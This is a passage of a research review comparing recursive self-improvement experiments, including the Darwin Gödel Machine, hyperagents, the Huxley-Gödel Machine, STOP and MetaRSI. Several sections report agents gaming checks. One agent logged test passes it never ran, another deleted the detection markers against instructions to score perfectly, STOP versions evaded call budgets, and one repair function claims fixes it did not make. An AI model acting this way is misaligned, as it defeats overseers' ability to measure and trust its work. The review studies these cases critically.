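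| SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Same benchmark, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Same benchmark, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent from the SWE-bench run gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, nearly as much as the 16.5 points gained by the agent developed there. The agent from the Polyglot run carried over much less well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its improvements generalize across models too, but gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points are small enough to be due to chance. That run tested its agents with o3-mini, so its edits may have suited that model in particular. Skills did carry over between programming languages, since an agent developed only on Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as one developed on all of them.

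### The run with a fixed improver

All of these tests measure the final agent. To study the improver, Zhang and colleagues reran the loop with the original agent writing every edit, no matter which version the loop had chosen as the parent. The best agent from this run scored 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.0% on the Polyglot development tasks, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% when the improver could change.

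A fixed improver achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, so most of the rise did not require a better improver. The remaining 11 and 10 points are the measured benefit of letting the improver change. With the fixed improver, gains came early and then tapered off.

The two runs also differed in how often an edit broke the agent. Over 80 iterations on SWE-bench, 51.3% of the children (about 41) could still edit code when the improver could change, compared with 32.5% (26) when it couldn't. This rate measures the improver more directly than the final score does, because the improver's job is to write edits that work.

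The 10-point gap on Polyglot is unlikely to be luck. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap is large if runs with the fixed improver vary about as much. Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs with the fixed improver, and no repeats at all on SWE-bench, where one run of the full system took about two weeks.

Unequal spending is a more serious problem for the comparison. The SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 when the improver could change and about $10,000 when it was fixed. Part of the difference comes from testing, since more of the children in the first run worked and went on to the longer tests. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* warns that runs with the same number of generations may not use the same resources, and recommends also comparing improvers by evaluation calls, tokens and computing time. For $22,000,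 the fixed improver could have had about twice as many iterations. These might have added little, because its gains had tapered off, but no one has run them.

The comparison also covers only part of the improver. The same o1 procedure chose what to change in both runs, so only the skill of making those changes could improve. That skill is ordinary programming, which is why Zhang and colleagues could assume that a higher coding score means a better ability to self-modify. Sakana AI helped build the system, and its account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, presents this assumption as a finding.

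The results support the assumption only loosely. If the best coder were always the best improver, one might expect good results from always choosing the highest-scoring agent as the parent, as SICA does. When Zhang and colleagues tried this rule in their own system, it scored 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, hardly more than with the fixed improver. But the rule may have failed because a loop that always edits its best version can get stuck on a design with little room for improvement, however good the improver is. In the run that produced the 50.0% agent, two of that agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

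### Agents that gamed their score

An agent that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite the code that records what it does. Sakana AI describes an agent that produced a log showing that its tests had passed, although it had never run them. The log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent carried on as if its changes had passed. The fault came from the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which, when given very long inputs, sometimes wrote a tool's result as plain text without using the tool.

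Zhang and colleagues then ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations with the new goal of stopping the agent from inventing tool results. Their code added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent took three tasks and could score up to 2.

One agent reached 1.67 legitimately, after a line of edits that included several attempted remedies, such as deleting tool results from the output when no tool had run. Another got a perfect 2.0 after a line of only two edits, because it had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. Without them, the check could no longer detect the fault. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of gaming was more common when they left it visible.

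In the main experiments, the benchmark's own tests determined the score, so an invented log could mislead the agent but could not raise its score. Where an agent can influence its score, comparison with a fixed-improver run does not protect against gaming, because an improver that learned to game the score would also beat one that didn't.

### Hyperagents

The assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine fails for most work other than coding. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced hyperagents to avoid relying on it. A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains a task agent and an improver, called the meta agent. An edit can change either one, so the improver can get better even if the task doesn't involve programming.

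Both parts start out very simple. The task agent calls a model once and returns the response. The improver has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It receives the locations of the code and earlier test results, along with the number of iterations left, but its only instruction is to modify any part of the code. It has no separate model to diagnose failures. The rest of the loop resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's, with an archive and a similar formula for choosing parents. The hyperagent cannot change that formula, the model, the tasks or the grading.

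On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues then ran them on the two tasks that the original Darwin Gödel Machine had failed, combining paper acceptance prediction and reward design for a simulated four-legged robot in a single run. During development, the rewards had to teach the robot to walk forward. In the held-out test, they had to teach it to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

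The researchers ran each version of the loop five times, for 100 iterations each. The table gives the median scores on the held-out tests, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Job | Starting agent | Fixed improver | Changing improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |

Much of the large gap in paper review comes from the wrong answer format that gave the starting agent its zero. An agent that got none of its first ten papers right took no further tests, so an improver that never fixed the format would have stayed at zero. At one point in development, an agent that accepted 99% of the papers scored 0.49, so any agent that answered in the right format could have scored most of the 0.710.

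The robot result is easier to interpret because the starting agent sometimes produced a reward that worked. The fixed improver achieved about half of the total gain, similar to the share in the coding experiments.

The edits to the improver suggest why it did better. It started with no instruction to study past results, and several edits made up for this. One added code to summarize successes and errors from earlier tests, another recorded scores across versions, and a third stored conclusions in a memory file for later iterations to read. In one entry, the improver wrote that version 55 was accurate but too harsh on papers, version 64 was better balanced, and the next edit should combine the two. The improver also added a check for one-sided answers. After a correction, the score of the agent that had accepted nearly every paper rose from 49% to 63%.

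*MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026), which describes another system that revises its own improvement process, proposes a similar explanation for why fixed improvers stall. The improver keeps diagnosing the remaining failures in the same unhelpful way and cannot change how it diagnoses them.

Later results for evolved hyperagents on new tasks are less favorable. *RecurSciBench* (2026) developed four agent systems on scientific research problems, producing six evolved versions of each, and tested these versions on 20 other tasks. Only two of the six hyperagents beat their starting point overall. The effects were small for all four systems, ranging from a loss of 3.34% to a gain of 2.62%.

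### Measuring the improver with imp@k

To measure an improver directly, Zhang and colleagues introduced a metric called improvement@k, or imp@k. It takes an improver *M*, a starting task agent *A*, a search procedure *G* that determines how the loop chooses parents, and a set of tasks *T*. *M* may generate up to *k* new task agents by editing *A* and its descendants, but *M* itself does not change. The formal definition is:

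imp@k(*M*, *A*, *G*, *T*) = max Evaluate(*A*′, *T*) − Evaluate(*A*, *T*)

The maximum is over all the new agents *A*′ that *M* generates. In the experiments, the researchers picked the best new agent by its score on separate validation tasks, then measured its gain on the test tasks.

For an invented example, let *k* be 3 and let the starting agent score 12% on the test. The improver generates three agents:

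| New agent | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 25% |
| Second | 45% | 38% |
| Third | 40% | 41% |

The second agent has the best validation score, so imp@3 is 38 − 12 = 26 points. Choosing the agent with the highest test score would have given 29 points, but some of that could be luck, because the same test would have both selected the agent and measured it.

If another improver starts from the same agent and gets an imp@3 of 10 points, the first improver is better from that start. Used this way, imp@k estimates *g*(*s*, *I*), the expected gain when improver *I* works on system *s* with a given budget. But the budget is a number of new agents, and one improver may use more resources on each agent than another. The metric also weights every point equally, although going from 70% to 80% is usually harder than from 0% to 10%.

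### Moving an improver to a new job

Zhang and colleagues used imp@50 to test whether what an improver had learned would help with a different task. From each of the five runs on paper review and robot rewards, they chose the hyperagent whose descendants had improved the most in the fewest steps. They kept these improvers fixed throughout the test. The new task was to grade solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, with human experts' marks as the standard.

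The original improver had a median imp@50 of 0.0, and the five from the earlier runs had a median of 0.630. The researchers ran the same test on agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose instruction procedure people had adapted to paper review and robot rewards. These agents also had a median of 0.0, so their gains at the earlier jobs had not made them better at improving a grader.

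Chen and colleagues objected that each hyperagent in this experiment brought its evolved task agent as well as its improver. The old and new task agents both scored zero at grading, but one could still have been much easier to improve.

The version of the paper dated 3 November 2026 reports an experiment that separates the two parts. Zhang and colleagues went through the chain of edits behind each chosen hyperagent and removed the edits to its task agent, its improver, both or neither. They then ran 50 iterations of the grading job from each combination:

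| Parts from the earlier run | Smallest gain in five runs | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Improver only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The key comparison is between "neither" and "improver only", because both begin with the original task agent. The smallest gain with an evolved improver far exceeded the largest gain with the original one. If the choice of improver made no difference, the chance that all five results with an evolved improver would beat all five with the original would be only 1 in 252. This largely answers the objection and is good evidence that the loop had produced better improvers, at least for this starting point.

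However, the original task agent scored zero at grading because, as in paper review, its answers were in the wrong format. Much of the evolved improvers' advantage could therefore come from finding and fixing a simple fault that the original improver usually missed. The improvers also had the same number of iterations but not necessarily the same amount of computing, since an evolved improver may call the model more often in each iteration, up to a time limit. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison with equal computing to future work.

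A longer experiment, in which the improvers could keep changing throughout each 200-iteration run, suggests that the advantage was mainly speed. Runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, and runs that began with the original hyperagent reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say the results suggest that self-improvements could compound, but they also say that their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement and that progress leveled off within a few hundred iterations. A head start that nearly disappears is not evidence of compounding as defined here, which requires later rounds to yield more for the same resources.

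The researchers also gave an evolved improver a more polished system to work on, a grader that people had designed. The grader's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. There was no run in which the original improver started from the same grader, so there is no way to tell whether the evolved improver was any better at this harder job.

### What a gap between the two runs means

If the choice of improver never mattered, a run with a fixed improver and a run with a changing one would have the same expected result. A reliable gap between them therefore shows that, at some point, a changed improver did something better than the original would have. A single run, however long, cannot show this. The gap is also the most useful figure in practice for someone building a loop, since it estimates how much better the final system will be if the improver may change.

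But a gap doesn't show that the last improver is better than the first. After the first edit, the two runs are working on different systems. Suppose that both start at 20% and go as follows:

| Round | Gain with fixed improver | Score | Gain with changing improver | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 28% | 8 | 28% |
| 2 | 4 | 32% | 10 | 38% |
| 3 | 3 | 35% | 1 | 39% |

The run with the changing improver finished 4 points ahead, but in the third round its improver raised the score by only 1 point, while the original improver raised it by 3. The later improver may have become worse than the original, or a system at 38% may simply be harder to improve than one at 32%. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the original improver a copy of the system at 38%.

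The size of the gap also depends on how good the original improver was. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept theirs simple to leave plenty of room for improvement. People can also make some of those improvements by hand. On paper review and robot rewards, the hyperagents did not score significantly higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine once people had adapted its instruction procedure.

The same pattern appeared when Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Averaged over the two jobs, the loop scored 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 when the agents started from random choice and could rewrite the rule, and 0.532 with the formula people had written. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the order suggests that a fixed improver would be harder to beat if people had worked on it first.

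## Experiments that score an agent by its descendants

A loop that always edited its highest-scoring agent would have passed over two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that a coding agent's own score poorly predicts the quality of the versions that descend from it, so they built a search that judges each agent by those descendants. They named it after the biologist Julian Huxley, from whom they borrowed the concept of a clade, a common ancestor and all of its descendants.

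### How well a score predicts descendants

Wang and colleagues ran SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and their own Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) from the same starting agent. For each version produced in a run, they recorded the highest score that any of its descendants had reached. They then correlated these scores with the measure the system had used to judge each version. A correlation of 1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

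SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine judge a version by its own benchmark score. HGM uses the share of tests passed across the version's clade, which is the version and all its descendants. Because those tests could include the result to be predicted, the researchers left out the version's own tests and the entire branch containing its best descendant when calculating HGM's measure.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
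|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures count versions more heavily when more test results support the prediction. The highest correlation for an agent's own score is 0.444, so the score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how good the best descendant becomes. Wang and colleagues call this the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch", where metaproductivity is an agent's potential to give rise to better agents.

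Part of the mismatch could be noise. A score from a few dozen tasks is rough, and errors in two measurements weaken the correlation between them. The highest score among the descendants also tends to rise with the number of descendants. If every descendant would solve half of all tasks and is tested on ten, the best of two will score about 59% on average and the best of ten about 74%.

The evidence for the comparison between the systems is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. Each correlation comes from a different run with different versions, and Wang and colleagues do not report how well an agent's own score would have predicted its descendants' performance in the HGM run. HGM's measure also uses tests of other descendants, so it is based on more information. On SWE-bench Verified, HGM's unweighted correlation is only slightly higher than SICA's.

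### Clade metaproductivity

The quantity that HGM tries to estimate is clade metaproductivity, or CMP. For an agent *a* in a tree of versions *T*, it is

CMP(*T*, *a*) = E[max *U*(*a*′)]

Here *U* is an agent's true performance on the benchmark. The maximum is over every agent *a*′ in the clade of *a* when the search ends, including *a* itself, and E is the average over all the ways the search could continue. This form assumes the search can identify the best agent. The general definition replaces the maximum with the performance of whichever agent the search would pick from the clade.

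Consider an invented family tree in which agents P and Q are children of the same starting agent:

| Agent | Parent | Tasks passed | Tasks taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Starting agent | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| P1 | P | 9 | 20 | 45% |
| P2 | P | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Q | Starting agent | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Q1 | Q | 11 | 20 | 55% |
| Q2 | Q1 | 24 | 40 | 60% |

P beats Q by 10 points, but P's children score lower than P, while Q has a grandchild, Q2, that scores 60%. If the search ended here and the scores were exact, the best agent in P's clade would be P itself, at 50%, and the best in Q's clade would be Q2. A search that kept only P would have ended 10 points lower. One finished tree gives only one sample of each agent's CMP, because another run from the same two agents could turn out differently.

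### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues justify CMP by relating it to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. They consider a simplified machine that holds two agents, a parent and its child, and has a known number of modifications left. At each step, the machine either makes the child the new parent or keeps the old parent, and the chosen parent then produces a new child. When no modifications remain, the machine returns one of its two agents.

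Their theorem states that, in this setting, a machine with access to the true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. Once the machine keeps one agent and discards the other, it can't go back, so any agent it eventually returns must belong to the clade of the one it kept. An agent's CMP is therefore the expected performance of the final result if the machine keeps that agent. Comparing the two CMPs tells the machine which choice is better, which a Gödel machine would have had to prove.

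The theorem requires several assumptions:

- Only the performance of the final agent counts.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the task or what happened before.
- The machine knows exactly how to calculate performance.
- Proofs cost nothing, and each modification uses exactly one unit of a known budget.

Schmidhuber's original machine had to account for the time it spent on proofs, and it could not reset its environment and try again. The theorem also assumes that the true CMP is known, which leaves out the hardest part of the problem, working out which agent has the more promising future. It gives no guarantee for a search that uses an estimate of CMP, as HGM must.

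### How HGM searches

HGM estimates an agent's CMP by dividing the number of tests its clade has passed by the number taken. In the example, P's clade has passed 27 of 60, or 45%, and Q's has passed 43 of 80, or 54%. This is an average, whereas CMP concerns the best member of the clade. To bring the estimate closer to CMP, HGM gives more tests to agents that do well, which increases their weight in the average. Q2 took 40 tests, so it has twice the weight of Q or Q1.

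To choose which agent to modify next, HGM uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between options whose success rates are uncertain. For each option, the method randomly draws a plausible success rate, given the results so far, and then picks the option with the highest draw. An option with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it sometimes wins and gets another chance. HGM makes each draw from a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion:

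Beta(τ(1 + passes in the clade), τ(1 + failures in the clade))

With τ at 1, Q's draw would beat P's about 85% of the time. If HGM used only the agents' own results, P would win about 73% of the time. Every agent in the tree enters the same draw, so Q also competes with Q1 and Q2. The number τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it grows during the run. This narrows the distributions and makes the search less exploratory. With half the budget left, τ is 2 and Q would beat P about 92% of the time.

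HGM also separates making agents from testing them. At each step, it either makes a new agent or gives an existing one a single further task, whereas SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test each new version on a batch of tasks as soon as they make it. HGM makes a new agent whenever *N*^0.6 is at least the number of agents in the tree, where *N* is the number of tests so far. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. A second Thompson draw, this time from each agent's own results, selects the agent for the next test, so an agent that fails its first few tasks uses little of the budget.

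Because the steps are separate, HGM can run many at once, and each processor starts a new step as soon as it finishes the last. Wang and colleagues noticed that this inflated new agents' scores, because easy tasks finish sooner than hard ones. Many agents passed their first ten tests, and then their success rates fell. The bias had almost disappeared once an agent had taken 50 tests, but with 800 tests spread over 55 agents, the average agent takes only about 15.

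### Results on coding benchmarks

Each system had a budget of 800 tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers used a subset of 60 tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5 writing the modifications and the cheaper GPT-5 mini taking the tests. On Polyglot, they used two sizes of the open model Qwen3-Coder.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
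| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA's run on SWE-bench Verified broke down after 360 tests, when its inputs repeatedly became too long for the model. The experiments with all three systems cost about $5,000 overall.

HGM finished first on both benchmarks, but on SWE-bench Verified it solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, 34 to 32. Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the difference could easily be luck. HGM's saving in computing time was much larger, a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench Verified and 6.9 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this saving to running steps in parallel, which would also help a search that ignored descendants.

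The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of CMP. If every version took all 60 tasks, 800 tests would cover only about 13 versions, whereas HGM's rule allows about 55. HGM could therefore have done better just because it tried more modifications. The researchers don't report the run that would test this, in which HGM uses each agent's own score instead of the clade's and everything else stays the same.

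In a larger experiment, HGM used 8,000 tests and all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It started from a simpler agent with a longer time limit, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than any agent designed by people for GPT-5 mini on the benchmark's leaderboard. That is a development score. For a fairer test, Wang and colleagues moved the final agent to SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks, 93 of them also in SWE-bench Verified:

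| Agent | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent with GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
| HGM's agent with GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| HGM's agent with GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |
| SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |

HGM's agent scored 5.3 points higher than the starting agent on unseen tasks, which is good evidence that HGM improved the agent's general coding ability. On the same tasks, it solved one more than SWE-agent, the human-designed system that led SWE-bench Lite among those with officially checked results. The margin was one task both with GPT-5 mini and when HGM's agent used GPT-5 and SWE-agent used Claude. In the October 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues had reported 47.8% with GPT-5, which put HGM's agent one task behind. These results support the claim that HGM's agent matched the best human design.

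The researchers do not report the starting agent's score with GPT-5, so it is unclear how much of the 48.8% came from the evolved harness and how much from the stronger model. On SWE-bench-Live Lite, a newer benchmark, the agent scored 27.0% with GPT-5.1 Codex mini, while the previous leader scored 24.7%.

### Skill, starting point and luck

CMP is a sensible target for a search whose only aim is a good final agent, but it does not measure self-modification capacity, because an agent belongs to its own clade and so its own performance counts toward its CMP. An agent that solves 70% of tasks but breaks whenever it tries to edit itself would have a CMP of 70%. An agent that starts at 40% and has descendants that reach 60% would have a lower CMP, although it is better at improving itself. Subtracting an agent's own performance from its CMP would remove this problem.

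Because each agent in HGM edits only itself, the subtraction would still not separate skill from room for improvement, as in Chen and colleagues' example of X and Y. A clade's results also reflect the skill of later generations, since Q1, not Q, wrote the edit that produced Q2.

A parent's score can fail to predict its descendants' scores even when the improver never changes. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for better algorithms for training language models, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposing every change. In 11 of 21 rounds, the highest-scoring parent did not produce the best descendant. When the researchers compared parents in pairs, the higher-scoring parent had the lower-scoring best descendant in 26 of 50 cases. One algorithm scored 44.2, below the starting algorithm's 47.8. A proposal to fix its weakness scored 50.9, and a revision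 of that scored 52.5, the best of the 64 algorithms in the run. These algorithms did not write their own successors, so differences in self-modification skill cannot explain the mismatch. The correlations for SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine could likewise reflect differences in the starting points more than differences in the improvers.

CMP also depends on the search, so the same agent would have a higher CMP with a larger budget or a better rule for choosing parents. In HGM, an agent whose first child does badly is less likely to get another, so the search may never produce the new evidence needed to correct a low estimate of that agent's CMP.

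A new agent has no descendants, so at first HGM can judge it only by its own tests, the measure that Wang and colleagues criticize. Before the agent has taken any tests, HGM cannot tell an edit that fixes a serious fault from one that breaks the agent. Darzi, Balija and He (2026) prove in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* that the draw for an untested agent averages 50% whatever the edit was.

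Since all the evidence is benchmark results, a clade can also look productive because its members have improved at the benchmark's particular tasks. The scores do not measure how an edit changed the improver either. Wang and colleagues highlight one modification as an example of an agent that began making several self-modifications per instruction. In the printed code, an error-repair function only writes messages about what it "would attempt" to fix, then reports that it has attempted a repair.

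### Later tests of the method

Other researchers soon adopted the idea. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, average the scores of an agent's clade instead of counting passes, so the method also works for tasks with graded scores. *Beyond the Node* (2026) applies Thompson sampling over clades to the automatic design of heuristics, which are rules of thumb for solving hard problems.

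For their work on the Mendel Gödel Machine, Liu and colleagues reran HGM, a rival method, with the model Qwen3.6 and 200 tests. The score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% on the SWE-bench Verified subset and from 50.8% to 77.9% on Polyglot. The harness HGM developed on Polyglot lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro. The agent developed on SWE-bench Verified also gained 10 points when run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 25 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

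Darzi and colleagues provide the closest thing to a replication with repeat runs. They tested a simplified version of HGM's rule for choosing parents twelve times in each of four settings. Their main rival method scores several proposed edits before running any of them, using the parent's pass rate and eight numbers that summarize the text of the edit. They also tried a version that uses the parent's pass rate alone. All methods had the same total number of tests. The table shows average scores on held-out tasks from Polyglot and from HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems:

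| Method | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | Polyglot, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Parent's pass rate alone | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
| HGM's rule | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| Scoring edits in advance | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

HGM's rule improved on the starting agent by 3.7 to 6.6 points and beat the parent's pass rate in all four settings, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. Scoring edits in advance did slightly better than HGM's rule. Darzi and colleagues report an interval of −0.87 to 4.70 points for this difference on HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, so the two methods may be equally good.

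The advantage of HGM's rule over the parent's pass rate is weak evidence for judging agents by their descendants. The method that used the pass rate spent most of its tests on a preliminary stage and then made only 24 new agents, while the method that used HGM's rule made 144 on Polyglot and 176 on HumanEval+. Darzi and colleagues also tested every new agent immediately on a full batch of tasks, which removes HGM's separation of making and testing. They describe the draw inconsistently, sometimes as using the results of the whole clade and sometimes as using only the agent's own, so it is uncertain how closely their rule follows the original.

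## Experiments that start two improvers from the same point

How well an agent's descendants perform depends on both its skill at editing and how much room for improvement it started with. Comparing two improvers that start from the same point separates these factors, but few researchers have run this comparison, and the oldest example dates from 2023.

### STOP, a program that improves programs

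In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023, presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024), Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues took a short program that improves other programs and applied it to its own code.

The program, called the seed improver, takes a utility function *u* that scores solutions, a current solution *s*, which is itself a piece of code, and a language model *L*. It asks the model for several better versions, scores each with *u* and returns the best one:

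*s*′ = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)

To turn the improver on itself, the researchers needed a way to score improvers. They used the average score of the solutions that an improver returns over a set of tasks, which they call its meta-utility, *û*:

*û*(*I*) = average of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)) over the tasks

The improver's own code can now take the place of the solution, and *û* can take the place of *u*. In round *t*, the previous improver writes the next one:

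*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

The model's weights stay the same throughout, so only the code around the model can improve.

The main task was learning parity with noise. A program sees strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program must predict the correct labels of new strings. The loop used 20 instances of this problem, and the researchers tested each improver on 50 others. Every improver started from the same simple program.

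With GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61%, and the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds. But the seed was easy to beat. A simple human-written improver, which keeps improving its best solution until the budget runs out, scored 64.2%.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, from round 4, and gave it five tasks that had played no part in its development:

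| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the round 4 improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance, a puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT, satisfying a logical formula | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut, dividing a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

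The later improver did better on all five new tasks. The researchers had picked it for its score on the parity task, but that choice cannot explain its gains on the others. The code GPT-4 wrote for itself used standard search methods. One version keeps the three best solutions and alternates between refining them and trying something new.

The same loop failed with weaker models. With GPT-3.5, only 12% of 25 runs gained 3% or more, and the average score fell. Mixtral, an open model, also got worse, though more slowly. The seed improver scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4, so a poor start does not explain GPT-3.5's decline. GPT-3.5 tended to propose edits, such as replacing random strings, that did little harm to a short solution but broke the improver's longer code. Some of its improvers returned their input unchanged, which ended progress. STOP uses each new improver to produce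 the next one, so one bad edit can spoil the rest of the run.

Equal budgets also needed outside enforcement. When the researchers did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, versions that ignored the limits scored better, and the loop selected them. In at least one proposed solution, the model tried to create a new copy of the language model object with a larger allowance.

STOP shows that a later improver can be better at improving small programs, but not that it is better at improving an AI system. Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver that does better on the tasks isn't necessarily better at optimizing itself, and they list their indirect measure as a limitation.

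### MetaRSI, two copies of one released system

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, ran the comparison on a whole AI system, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B together with its harness. The system can change itself by writing new training data, editing its harness, or training its weights on the data. A scheduler chooses which kind of change to make next, and can also rewrite the instructions for diagnosing failures and proposing changes of each kind. The same model fills all of these roles, without help from a stronger model.

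The system works in terms, using a fixed budget and releasing at most one new version in each. After each term, another agent reads the record of what worked and revises the scheduler's instructions, so the improver in the second term can differ from the one in the first.

After the first term, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the released system. The original improver worked on one copy and the updated improver on the other. The table shows how much more the updated improver gained on each benchmark:

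| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Advantage of the updated improver |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 89 | 1.6 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 1.7 points |
| Hard science questions from GPQA-Diamond | 100 | 2.6 points |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60 | 3.3 points |

On average, the original improver gained 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2.

The design is sound in the most important respects. Both improvers had the same allowance of tokens, processor hours, elapsed time, candidates and calls to the checking programs. Neither could change the test or the rule for releasing a version. All four benchmarks use programs or answer keys for grading, which leaves little room for a judge's bias. Each figure is an average over five independent runs, more than most studies of such loops report.

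But Tan and colleagues give no measure of spread for the 4.9 and 7.2, which matters because the difference is only 2.3 points. If the five attempts at each task were independent, chance in solving the tasks would give that difference a standard error of up to about 1.3 points, and variation in what the improvers found would add to it. The updated improver was ahead on all four benchmarks, so its advantage is more likely real than not, but the result isn't decisive.

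The budgets were equal only for the improvement work. The researchers separately metered the resources used to revise the improver. That is reasonable for finding out which improver is better, but judging whether the revision was worthwhile would require counting those resources too.

The researchers also let both versions continue to a fifth term. The total gain reached 26.2 points with updates to the improver and 20.7 without them. The gain per term shrank in both runs, from 7.2 points in the second term to 1.4 in the fifth with updates, and from 4.9 to 0.7 without.

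Tan and colleagues describe this as compounding because the gap between the runs kept widening. But later terms produced smaller gains for the same budget, so this was not compounding in the sense used here. The extra gain from the updated improver also shrank, from 2.3 points in the second term to 0.7 in the fifth. These later figures cannot show whether the improver kept getting better, because the two runs no longer shared a starting point after the second term.

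### AIDE², an agent that rewrites a research agent

The most thorough outside testing of a self-improvement loop comes from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system of two nested loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a piece of code and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a model that the code trains. It writes successive versions until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, which covers both its own tokens and the cost of running the code, and then submits one of them. The agent sees only a public score while it works. The system scores the submitted version on private data hidden from the agent. The agent's grade is its average private score over all tasks.

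In the outer loop, another agent reads earlier research agents' code and grades, then rewrites the best agent so far. If the new agent earns a higher grade, the next rewrite starts from it. Because every agent has the same budget for each task, none can raise its grade by using more resources.

The tasks cover machine learning, designing heuristics for hard combinatorial problems, and building harnesses for language models. The inner loop ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the outer loop on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The starting agent was a stripped-down version of Weco's older agent, AIDE.

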